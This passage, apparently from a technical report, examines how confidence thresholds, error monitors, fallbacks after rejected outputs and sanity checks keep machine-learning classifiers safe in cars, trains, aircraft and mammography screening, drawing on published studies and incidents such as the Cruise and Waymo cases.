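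They also measure how far a score falls short of an ideal one that ranks every correct output above every wrong one. For a classifier with accuracy a and an acceptance rate c, the ideal accuracy among accepted outputs is

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

With an ideal confidence score, the sign classifier with 95% accuracy could accept 90% of signs without error, but the example threshold left errors in 1.1% of accepted labels. At an acceptance rate of 98%, even the ideal score would let through 3 errors in every 98 labels. Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to ambiguous inputs, a model too simple for the task, bad ranking, too little data, and other causes, including shifts in the inputs. The remedy depends on the cause. Collecting several labels per image, for example, helps with noisy labels but not with a model that is too small. In their experiments on image and language benchmarks,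 the only calibration methods that meaningfully improved the ranking were those that used the network's internal features.

The difference between calibration and ranking also appears in text classification. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) examines models that classify a text's sentiment towards a named entity, and tests whether low scores can identify records worth sending to a second model. The scores were visibly miscalibrated, especially at low confidence, where there were few examples. Withholding a moderate share of low-scoring outputs still often improved results on the rest, but at high rejection rates the results became unstable in small subsets. Sentiment classification is not safety-critical here, so this is weak evidence about whether a language model would abstain at the right moments when giving clinical advice or driving a car.

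### How wrong outputs get high scores

Networks can be overconfident even on inputs similar to their training data. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10. Three quarters of its wrong answers had a top probability above 0.7, and 63% had one above 0.8, so a system that accepted every output above 0.8 would have accepted most of the errors.

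Xiao and colleagues conclude that the top probability is unreliable. Their figures show that it is poorly calibrated, but not whether correct outputs scored even higher than wrong ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested this for a small convolutional network on the same collection. The correct output scored higher in about 94% of pairs of one correct and one wrong output. On familiar images, a threshold well above 0.8 may therefore remove many of the errors that a threshold of 0.8 lets through.

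Inputs far from the training data are a harder case. Many networks consist of units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. If an input moves ever further in one direction, it eventually enters a region without an end, where the raw number of each class changes at a constant rate. The gap between the top two then usually keeps growing. With two classes and a gap of t, the top probability is

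p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

which is 0.73 at t = 1, 0.993 at t = 5 and 0.99995 at t = 10. The input resembles the training data less and less while the score approaches 1. Khokhar and colleagues cite this result in their 2026 paper as a reason not to rely on the classifier's own uncertainty alone. Pixel values have a maximum, so no camera image can move away without limit, but the calculation does show that nothing in the network forces the score down when an input is strange.

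Ordinary changes in conditions also break calibration. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a ResNet-34 network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and finally 38%. To stay calibrated, the average confidence score would have to fall by the same amounts. Calibrating on the original images does not guarantee this, because it fits the score to conditions in which 94% of answers were right.

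An attacker can also deliberately raise the score of a wrong class by adjusting an input's pixels, much as training raises the score of the right class by adjusting the network's weights. Each change can be tiny because the effects add up. In a linear model with 100,000 pixels and an average weight of size 0.1, changing every pixel by 0.001 in the worst direction moves the raw number by 100,000 · 0.001 · 0.1 = 10, which is enough to raise the probability of a wrong class from 0.7% to 99.3%. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep adjusting the pixels until the score exceeds it. Ferreira and colleagues warn that such inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too, and they call for specific defences.

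### Why a threshold of 0.999 is hard to check

A designer who uses Chow's rule to set a threshold of 0.999 needs to know how often outputs that score about 0.999 are wrong. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 calibration signs score between 0.9985 and 0.9995. If the score is calibrated, the expected number of errors among them is 0.2, so the designer will probably see none. But at 95% confidence, zero errors in 200 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.5%, fifteen times the 0.1% that the score implies.

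At a threshold of 0.9, 200 signs with scores near the threshold would be far more useful, because about 20 of them should be wrong. That is enough to place the error rate between roughly 6% and 15%. To show that the error rate near 0.999 is at most 0.1%, the designer needs about 3,000 signs from that narrow band, all classified correctly. If the band contains 2% of all signs, this takes 150,000 labelled signs.

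Many networks give a large share of their outputs scores above 0.999, so there may be plenty of examples in that range. But few of them are errors, and only errors can reveal that the score is too high. Labeling mistakes make this worse. A score of 0.999 allows one error in 1,000 outputs, so if annotators mislabel one sign in 500, their mistakes alone produce twice as many apparent errors as the score allows.

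The computer's number format can also distort confidence scores. 16-bit numbers can represent only three values from 0.999 up to 1, which are about 0.99902, 0.99951 and 1 itself. The computer rounds every score in that range to one of these values, so their original order is lost. Jaeger and colleagues noticed the effect while trying to save disk space, then found it at the usual 32-bit precision too. Rounding affected 82% of the outputs of a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on CIFAR-10. The ranking measure was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit ones. Using 64-bit numbers for this one step takes almost no extra computing resources, so a designer should do it before concluding that the score is bad.

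### Comparing scores on the same errors

Four research fields develop scores for finding a classifier's errors, under the names misclassification detection, selective classification, out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty quantification. Each field had its own tests. Jaeger and colleagues put about a dozen scores from all four through the same tests, on six image collections, with familiar images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. They used the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted outputs averaged over all acceptance rates. For the plain top probability, some of the results were:

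| Image collection | Convolutional network, familiar images | Convolutional network, shifted images | Vision transformer, familiar images | Vision transformer, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56% | 9.3% | 0.10% | 0.98% |
| BREEDS (objects and animals) | 0.82% | 17.5% | 0.19% | 10.5% |
| CAMELYON-17 (tissue samples) | 1.0% | 14.3% | 0.01% | 6.3% |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 6.2% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 7.1% |

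In three of the four collections, the shift increased the average error among accepted outputs at least tenfold. Part of the increase comes from the classifier making more errors and part from the score ranking outputs less accurately. This measure does not separate the two, but only their combined effect matters for the system that acts on the outputs.

Jaeger and colleagues found that no specialised score beat the network's top probability across the whole range of tests. This held whether they took the top probability from a single run or averaged it over 50 runs with random neurons switched off. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs did best only when the test images were unrelated to the task, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles.

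The study is several years old and left out *deep ensembles*, which combine the answers of networks trained from different random starting points. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* lists these among the methods that can improve the ranking. The 2022 result is therefore a good reason to measure the top probability first, but it does not rule out a better method.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If scores fail on unfamiliar inputs, one remedy is *out-of-distribution detection*, which identifies those inputs and rejects them whatever their score. A detector typically records the network's internal features for the training images and measures how far a new image's features lie from them. One design, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features of each class and rejects any input whose features fall outside them.

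Guérin and colleagues object that a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. Suppose a classifier misreads 2% of 9,000 familiar signs, making 180 errors, and 20% of 1,000 unfamiliar signs partly covered in snow, making 200 errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject all 1,000 snowy signs and no others. It would miss 180 of the 380 errors and reject 800 signs that the classifier had read correctly.

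Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. This is easy in an experiment because the origin of every image is known. They tested two networks on each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which covered new classes, changes such as blur and brightness, and deliberate attacks. The classifier cannot be right about an image from a new class, so every rejection in the new-class tests was correct, but the detector still missed more than 7% of all errors in most of these tests. With changed or attacked images, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

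The 7% depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images a test contains. Suppose a test mixes 10,000 familiar images, 5% of them misclassified, with 10,000 images of unknown classes. There are then 10,500 errors, and the perfect detector misses the 500 on familiar images, or about 5%. With only 100 images of unknown classes, it misses the same 500 out of 600 errors, or 83%. On a road where unfamiliar objects are rare, a perfect detector could therefore miss most of the errors.

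Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on whether they measured how well the detectors caught the model's errors or how well they caught unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but this was not apparent from its results on unfamiliar images. They argue that researchers should judge every detector by the wrong outputs it rejects. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds for such monitors, adopts this criterion. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to vision-based aircraft landing and counts an input as safe if the model is acceptably accurate on it, so the criterion also works for numerical outputs, which are never exactly right.

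The criterion also led to a small improvement in detectors. The ResNet-34 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the features of these images were often far from the rest of their class, which stretched the boxes fitted to each class. When Guérin and colleagues excluded the misclassified images when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%. The share of its rejections that were correct stayed at about 68%, although a statistical test found a slight decline.

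This criterion undervalues detecting unfamiliar inputs. The statistical guarantees for a threshold hold only for inputs like the calibration data. A classifier that was never tested in snow may read a snowy sign correctly, but there was no evidence beforehand that it would. Rejecting that sign lowers the acceptance rate but keeps the system within the conditions for which the guarantee was calculated. A designer may therefore want two detectors, one to find errors and one to reject inputs unlike those tested.

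### Checking the network's inner layers

The last layer of a network sometimes discards a correct answer that an earlier layer had already reached. Xiao and colleagues built a monitor called SelfChecker on this observation. It works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and record the output of every layer.
2. For each layer and each class, estimate where these outputs are dense and where they are sparse.
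3. For a new image, find the class whose training outputs are densest around the new output, separately for each layer.
4. Compare these classes with the network's final label. If at least half of the selected layers disagree with it, raise a provisional alarm.
5. Let a second selection of layers vote on an alternative label. Cancel the alarm if they return the original label.

The second vote can also raise an alarm that step 4 missed. Some layers are misleading for some classes, so SelfChecker tries every combination of layers on separate labelled images and keeps the best one for each class. With 20 layers, there are about a million combinations to try per class.

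On ordinary image collections, SelfChecker raised an alarm for 61% of wrong outputs on average and for 2% of correct ones. The averages conceal large differences. For the VGG-16 network, the published rates work out as follows per 10,000 images:

| Collection | Errors | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 113 | 84 | 29 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 783 | 386 | 397 | 107 |
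| CIFAR-100 | 3,321 | 2,797 | 524 | 439 |

Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker with three other monitors and found that it had the best balance of caught errors and false alarms. They did not compare it with a plain threshold on the top probability. Jaeger and colleagues later found that one of the three monitors, ConfidNet, did worse than an averaged top probability on familiar CIFAR images. SelfChecker's better performance than ConfidNet therefore does not show that using the inner layers adds anything to the simplest score.

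They also tested SelfChecker on two networks that steer a car. With the network DAVE-2, it caught 201 of 203 anomalous steering outputs, and a rival monitor designed for driving caught 156. SelfChecker's false-alarm rate was 9.4%, but because anomalies were rare, about two in three of its alarms were false. The check on ordinary images took about 35 milliseconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels roughly a metre.

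SelfChecker requires access to the network's internals and checks for a different symptom of error than the top probability does. Both methods assume that images in use resemble the training images.

### Combining several measures of uncertainty

SPROUT, a monitor that Khokhar and colleagues presented in 2026, takes the opposite approach and treats the classifier as a black box. It uses nine uncertainty measures. Some, such as the top probability and the entropy, come from the classifier's output. Others test whether the input resembles the training data, whether similar inputs get the same label, or whether other classifiers agree. Another classifier, the adjudicator, takes these measures as input and accepts or rejects the output.

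The adjudicator processes only the measures, not the original image or data record, so one adjudicator can serve many tasks. Khokhar and colleagues tested this on tables of data, such as network traffic or hard-disk readings, by training the adjudicator on 26 datasets and applying it to five others. For images, they trained it on three collections and applied it to a fourth.

The best result was for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on a dataset of network attacks. The classifier was wrong on 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT rejected 22.64%, including every error, so it rejected almost no correct outputs. On photographs of food, it cut the error rate of AlexNet, an older network, from 16.7% to 3.3%. It also removed nearly all errors on CIFAR-10, but reduced errors only slightly on photographs of flowers and of facial expressions. A designer can't tell beforehand which of these cases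 a new task will resemble, and so needs labelled data from that task to find out, even with a ready-made adjudicator.

Agreement with other classifiers influenced the adjudicator most. For images, it accounted for well over half of the total weight, while the measure of unfamiliarity accounted for only 9%. This is consistent with Guérin and colleagues' argument, but the test data came from random splits of the same datasets, so there were few unfamiliar inputs to detect.

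These experiments compared SPROUT only with having no monitor. They show that SPROUT removes errors, but not that it removes more than a threshold on the top probability would at the same rejection rate. If much stronger classifiers expose the errors of a weak one by disagreeing with it, as may have happened with logistic regression, the designer could use one of the stronger ones for the task instead. SPROUT also made classification four to five times slower, which is acceptable for inspecting hard disks but may not be for a car's camera.

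### What an imperfect score is still good for

Most of these criticisms do not rule out thresholds, because a score can be useful without being perfect or even calibrated. SelfChecker caught 84 of 113 errors on handwritten digits while rejecting just over 1% of all images. SPROUT reduced AlexNet's errors on food images by a factor of five. If a rejection causes little disruption, these are large gains for a measure that leaves the classifier unchanged.

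Rejecting an output often does little harm when the system gets several chances. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a car can usually reject an occasional reading of a traffic sign safely, provided that it recognises the sign early enough to respond. If a threshold rejects 30% of readings and the rejections are independent, the chance of rejecting ten in a row is about six in a million. Successive images of a snow-covered sign are not independent, so the calculation fits momentary glare much better than snow.

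Whether rejecting low-confidence outputs is enough depends on the target error rate. Reducing a 1% error rate to 0.2% means removing 80% of errors, which the better results above achieve. Reducing it to one in a million means removing 99.99% of them, and none of these studies comes near that with a useful acceptance rate over a range of conditions. Making the threshold stricter helps less and less, because the remaining errors have the highest scores, and removing them means rejecting most of the correct outputs as well.

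## What the system does after a rejection

A rejection leaves the system without an answer it needs. Khokhar and colleagues describe this as a shift of responsibility from the classifier to the surrounding system, which then has to run its own diagnosis or limit the damage. The shift makes the system safer only if the fallback is less dangerous than acting on the doubtful output. The rejection cost d in Chow's rule expresses this comparison as the ratio F / H, where F is the expected harm of the fallback and H is the expected harm of acting on a wrong output.

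A designer usually fixes d once, but F changes with the place and the traffic. In the earlier sign example, the threshold was worth having only if d was below 40%. Slowing down on an empty street easily meets that condition, but stopping suddenly in the fast lane of a motorway probably does not.

### A train, a car and an aircraft

A train on a signalled line can nearly always stop safely, because the signals keep the next train at a distance. There are exceptions, such as a burning train in a tunnel, which should usually leave the tunnel first. Otherwise a false rejection mostly causes delay, but enough delay can make the design unusable. Suppose that a camera on each train checks the track ten times a second, that one frame in 100,000 produces a false rejection, and that the train stops each time. Each train then stops about every 2 hours and 47 minutes. With 20 trains on the line, one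 of them stops about every eight minutes and holds up those behind it. Stopping only after many consecutive rejections avoids most of these stops, provided that the false rejections are momentary.

A designer cannot treat braking as a harmless response in the safety analysis. Two cases show why, although neither began with a low confidence score. In June 2022, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was turning left across oncoming traffic when its software judged that an approaching car was in its path and braked hard, and a crash followed. The software had made 123,560 such turns before, according to The Washington Times (2022). Two years later, Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up from behind. The recall notice, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), states that such braking can increase the risk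 of a crash.

An aircraft in flight has to keep flying after its software rejects an output. When a camera-based landing system has low confidence in its detection of the runway, the aircraft can break off the approach and climb away, but each attempt burns fuel, so it can do this only a limited number of times. During cruise, the fallback is a simpler control function or the crew. The fallback can fail even when the rejection is correct. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected when the readings became inconsistent. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand at night, stalled the aircraft. It hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

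### Fallbacks and the time they need

The cheapest fallback is to wait for more data. A detector that rejects one camera frame gets another a fraction of a second later, so the car can ignore the gap until the last moment at which braking still works. If the detector runs at f frames per second, the number of frames it can reject is

n = f · ((s − v² / 2a) / v − t), rounded down

where s is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, a the deceleration under braking, and t the delay from the camera to the brakes. The term v² / 2a is the braking distance.

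Take a shape at the roadside 25 m ahead that may be a pedestrian stepping out. The detector delivers 10 frames per second, the car brakes at 6 m/s², and the delay is 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), braking takes 16.1 m and the delay another 4.2 m, which leaves 4.7 m, or 0.34 seconds. The detector can reject three frames, and the car must act on the fourth:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Frames it can reject |
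|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 20 |
| 40 km/h | 13.6 m | 10 |
| 50 km/h | 20.2 m | 3 |
| 60 km/h | 28.1 m | none, and the car cannot stop in time |

If the fourth frame is also doubtful, the car has to brake without knowing what is there. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of being falsely rejected, this happens for one harmless shape in 10,000. A car that passes 50 such shapes a day would brake unnecessarily once every 200 days, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would do so five times a day. The real rate would be higher, because low sun that blinds the camera for a second spoils all four frames together.

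The table also shows that slowing down helps long before the car reaches a full stop. Driving at 40 km/h instead of 50 more than triples the number of frames the detector can reject. A car that slows down at its first doubtful frame therefore gains time for the next ones, but arrives slightly later. Braking from 50 km/h to a full stop takes 2.3 seconds at 6 m/s², plus the initial delay. Braking more gently, at 2 m/s², takes about 7 seconds and 48 m.

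A simpler function that is already running can take over faster than a car can stop. For a speed limit, this could be a lookup in a stored map, which takes milliseconds. The map will be wrong at new roadworks, so the car might use the lower of the map's limit and the limit on the last sign it read with confidence. If the simpler function has to start up first, the system needs another fallback until it is ready.

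Asking a person takes longest. The engineering firm Exponent reviewed the research on drivers' reactions for an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. Attentive drivers respond to an expected hazard in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, and to an unexpected one at night in about 2 to 3 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 to 42 m in 2 to 3 seconds, so it would reach the shape 25 m ahead before the driver responded. These figures are for people who are already driving, and someone who has to look up from a phone first will need more time.

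Designers can arrange several fallbacks in order. The same filing describes five "degraded states" for Cruise's cars, in which the manoeuvres become simpler as the car loses the ability to carry out complicated ones. With a minor malfunction, the car works until the end of its shift. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it finishes the trip under tighter limits. With worse damage, it pulls over, or slows gradually on its secondary system while avoiding places such as intersections. If it has lost its main driving function altogether, it stops quickly in its lane.

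### Mammography, where a rejection costs little

In the German breast-screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's X-rays. If either finds them suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, in which 12 sites added a classifier to this routine between July 2021 and February 2023. The final analysis covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists.

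The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. It classed another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but displayed an alert only if a radiologist had first read the images as unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The remaining 42% or so had no tag, and radiologists read them without help from the software. A car that rejected 42% of its outputs would be unusable, but here the fallback is the ordinary service, which is already staffed and does not have to respond within seconds. F is therefore close to zero, and the designers can have the software reject anything doubtful.

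Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, so the study did not randomise women between the two groups. The examinations differed as well, with 59.4% tagged normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group, where the radiologists did not see the tags. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and for which radiologists read the images:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group (260,739 women) | Control group (201,079 women) |
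|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment has a large effect, changing the recall rate with the software from clearly higher to slightly lower. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis with a placebo in place of the software and found a difference of only 0.8%, but the confidence interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percent remains possible.

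The alerts provide more direct evidence of a benefit. The software displayed them in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted 1,077. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 204 had cancer. They accounted for 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, although the second radiologist might have caught some of these anyway.

The "normal" tag was wrong at least 45 times in 262,055 examinations, or about once in 5,800. This count includes only cancers that radiologists found despite the tag. A cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed would appear later, often between screening rounds. CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate* notes that the investigators left the rate of such interval cancers to follow-up studies.

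PRAIM also did not test what happens when a clinic relies on the tag alone, because radiologists still read every tagged examination. The researchers instead calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged images, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower.

Other programmes have reduced human reading further. In the Swedish MASAI trial, about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist with AI support, which cut the reading workload by 44.3%, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Cancer detection was 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 with standard reading. In a British evaluation of Google's software, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, live data from 12 sites differed from the earlier test data, and the researchers had to recalibrate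 the threshold. In a clinic that relies on rejection, a shift like this can suddenly change the number of cases that reach the radiologists.

### When many rejections arrive at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost electricity and that robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi service, stood in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

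Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals one Saturday. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the traffic congestion. Waymo then paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

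If each moving car starts asking for help three times as often, half a fleet can end up blocking the road. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and a remote team can answer 20 requests a minute. Normally about 13 requests arrive per minute and nobody waits long. Then a power cut makes each car ask once for every 20 minutes of driving. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 40 requests a minute, twice what the team can answer. The queue therefore grows until only 400 cars are moving, which together send exactly 20 requests a minute. The other 400 stand still, each for about 20 minutes at a time.

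A power cut can make many cars request help at once. If the requests were independent, a minute with 40 of them would almost never occur, and a company could staff the team for slightly more than the average. A power cut can also damage the fallback. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile networks, and pointed out that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff who handle each car separately may struggle with this, because they have to free certain cars before others can move.

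Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This reduces requests for remote help when many cars would otherwise send them at once. Its safety depends on how often a remote answer had changed what the car was about to do, which Waymo's post does not report. If the answer was nearly always "go ahead", most of the requests were false rejections and the change adds little risk. A designer could also give each car a default action for when no answer comes within, say, 30 seconds, so that it does not stand in the intersection until someone is free.

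### A fallback that injured a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked but struck her at about 30 km/h, ran over her with its front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Within about a twentieth of a second it began to move again, and it dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h before it stopped.

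Cruise's software had started a pull-over, a fallback meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" away from traffic. The collision triggered it rather than a low confidence score, but a system that rejects an output may well use the same manoeuvre. The Exponent investigation in Cruise's filing traced the decision to two errors. The collision detector wrongly placed the pedestrian at the side of the car, and the software responded to a side impact by pulling over, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The car was also already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but a map error led the software to treat that position as unacceptable.

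Pulling over requires the car to know where everyone around it is, but its tracking of the pedestrian had failed. Standing still requires much less information, which is a good reason to choose a fallback that does not depend on the data the system has just lost. The car eventually stopped because its wheels were turning at inconsistent speeds, which put it into a degraded state. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, writes that it might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian up to 30 m.

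Koopman also notes that remote staff had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when the pull-over was already under way. If the car had stayed where it was, they would have had its video and audio a little over three seconds after it stopped. Koopman argues that such a short wait is justified after a collision, despite any pressure to keep traffic moving. Stranded Cruise cars had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets, and he suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. False rejections can therefore do harm indirectly, because designers whose cars often stop for no good reason have a motive to make them move again sooner.

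Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 driving systems. Cruise changed the collision software and reported that the car would have remained stationary with the update.

### People as the fallback

A person who takes over the rejected cases gets the harder ones, so the workload falls by a smaller percentage than the number of cases. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. The normal-tagged examinations made up 59% of the total but only 46% of the reading time. A clinic that stopped reading them would save that 46%, and its radiologists would read only the images that the software could not clear.

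Rare rejections cause a different problem because people respond more slowly to hazards they do not expect, as the reaction times above show, and someone who has watched a system work for weeks will expect very few. Yet PRAIM's radiologists did not rush through their rare alerts. The software displayed alerts in about 20 examinations per radiologist over 20 months, about one a month, and the median reading time for these examinations was 99 seconds. The task made this possible because the alert interrupted the radiologists and marked a place to look, the image did not change while they thought, and they had already formed an opinion. A driver who has to take over from a car has few of these advantages.

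People may also pay less attention to the outputs that the system accepts. The median reading time was 16 seconds for normal-tagged examinations and 30 seconds for untagged ones, though the normal-tagged ones may simply have been easier. Radiologists who could see the normal tag found 20 cancers among the examinations that had it, or one in 7,700, compared with 25, or one in 4,300, in the control group, where the tag was hidden. This difference would be expected if the tag made radiologists less careful. But the counts are small, the groups were not randomly assigned, and radiologists who could see the tag sent slightly more of these women for further tests (1.2% against 1.1%), which suggests the opposite.

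## Sanity checks against facts the model did not supply

A confidence threshold cannot remove a wrong output with a high score, because the score comes from the same network that made the mistake. A *sanity check* compares the output, or the input, with a coarse fact or limit that engineers know independently of the model. If a detector reports a pedestrian 12 metres tall, the software can reject the report even if its confidence score is 0.999.

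Such checks are much older than machine learning. The literature on fault-tolerant software has long included the acceptance test, which Myllyaho and colleagues treat as another name for an output checker. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, lists range checks and plausibility checks among its methods for detecting software errors. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through the standard's software requirements to see which of them still work for learned components. They also define a *partial specification*, which makes the idea of a sanity check precise. It is a condition that every correct pair of input and output must satisfy:

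for every input I that satisfies *pre*, the pair (I, F(I)) satisfies *post*

Here F is the function that the component should compute, *pre* limits the inputs to which the rule applies, and *post* states what must be true of the output for those inputs. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each input, while a partial one can allow several. A sanity check tests the output against a partial specification while the system is running, so an output can pass and still be wrong. For example, if the sign classifier reads a 30 sign as "80", the label passes any check that such a speed limit exists, but full verification would have to reject it.

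For a detector that answers yes or no, Salay and Czarnecki distinguish *necessary* conditions, which expose false alarms, from *sufficient* conditions, which expose misses. A pedestrian must be less than 8 feet (2.44 m) tall, so a "pedestrian" above that height is probably something else. A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is a pedestrian, so the detector must be wrong if it reports nobody there.

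Missing a pedestrian is usually more dangerous than raising a false alarm, but it is also harder to check for. Software that looks for legs and a torso must first recognise them, and they are as hard to specify as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Checking a detected pedestrian's height takes only an angle and a distance, but easy checks like this mostly remove false alarms.

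### A bird at high altitude

Suppose a drone is flying at 30,000 feet and its classifier labels a shape ahead "bird" with a score of 0.97. Serban writes that drones at high altitudes cannot encounter birds, so the system can reject the prediction or switch to a fail-safe mode. The altimeter is a conventional instrument and shares nothing with the classifier that would make both fail together.

The weak part of the check is the claim about birds. On 29 November 1973, a Rüppell's vulture hit an airliner at 37,000 feet over Abidjan in Ivory Coast and damaged an engine, which the crew had to shut down. Laybourne (1974), in *Collision between a vulture and an aircraft at an altitude of 37,000 feet*, identified the species from five complete and 15 partial feathers, and also listed earlier high-altitude records. Guinness World Records' *Highest flying birds* adds a flock of swans, and AVweb's *Extreme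 Altitude Bird Strike Prompts Action* a collision with an Indian Air Force transport aircraft:

| Height | Bird | Type of record |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 ft | Mallard, Nevada, 1962 | Collision |
| Over 22,000 ft | Species not yet identified, Indian Air Force | Collision |
| Over 24,000 ft | Bearded vultures | Sighting |
| 27,000 ft | About 30 whooper swans, 1967 | Flock in flight |
| 29,000 ft | Geese over the Himalayas | Sighting |
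| 37,000 ft | Rüppell's vulture, Ivory Coast, 1973 | Collision |

The identification of the 1973 vulture is secure, but its height is less certain. Laybourne gives the altitude the pilot recorded shortly after the impact. Sierra Club's *Rüppell's Vultures* notes that nobody has recorded the species at such a height since, and that experts suspect the aircraft's airstream sucked the bird in from lower down. Even without this case, a 20,000-foot limit would have rejected a correct "bird" label in the other five. A 30,000-foot limit would have rejected only the disputed one. Height above the ground may matter too, since a drone at 20,000 feet over the Himalayas can be close to a ridge.

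Birds are still very rare at these heights, and AVweb reports that most strikes happen below 500 feet. The altimeter reading is good evidence against a bird, though not proof. Suppose one in 10 million images taken at the drone's altitude shows a real bird. The classifier recognises 90% of these birds and wrongly reports a bird in one of every 100,000 other images. In a billion images, it produces 90 true reports and about 10,000 false ones. Rejecting every report makes sense only if missing a real bird is less than about 111 times as bad as reacting to a false report. If the drone reacts by changing course slightly, a false report does almost no harm, and the drone should probably react to every report.

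If the classifier reports a bird when the altimeter reads 30,000 feet, the label is doubtful, but something still triggered the detection, and it could be another aircraft. The software can change the label from "bird" to "unidentified object" and keep avoiding it, which is much safer than deleting the detection.

### Kinds of check and the correct values they reject

Most sanity checks fall into five groups, according to what they test. Each can also reject a value that is correct:

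| What the check tests | Example of a rule | Correct value that the rule would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the input | Ignore camera images that are almost black | A lit sign on an otherwise dark road |
| Limits on the output | Cap the torque that a learned controller can request | Full torque to escape a collision |
| Physical plausibility | Reject a "pedestrian" more than 8 feet tall | A person on a ladder |
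| Consistency over time | Reject a pedestrian who moves faster than 15 m/s | A pedestrian whom another car has just hit |
| Agreement with a map or second sensor | Reject a speed limit that differs from the map | A temporary sign at roadworks |

Measurement errors can also make a sanity check reject a correct detection. Software usually calculates an object's height from its distance and the angle it fills in the image, so overestimating the distance by 25% makes a 2-metre person appear 2.5 metres tall. The 8-foot (2.44-metre) rule then rejects a real pedestrian, even though the fact behind the rule is correct.

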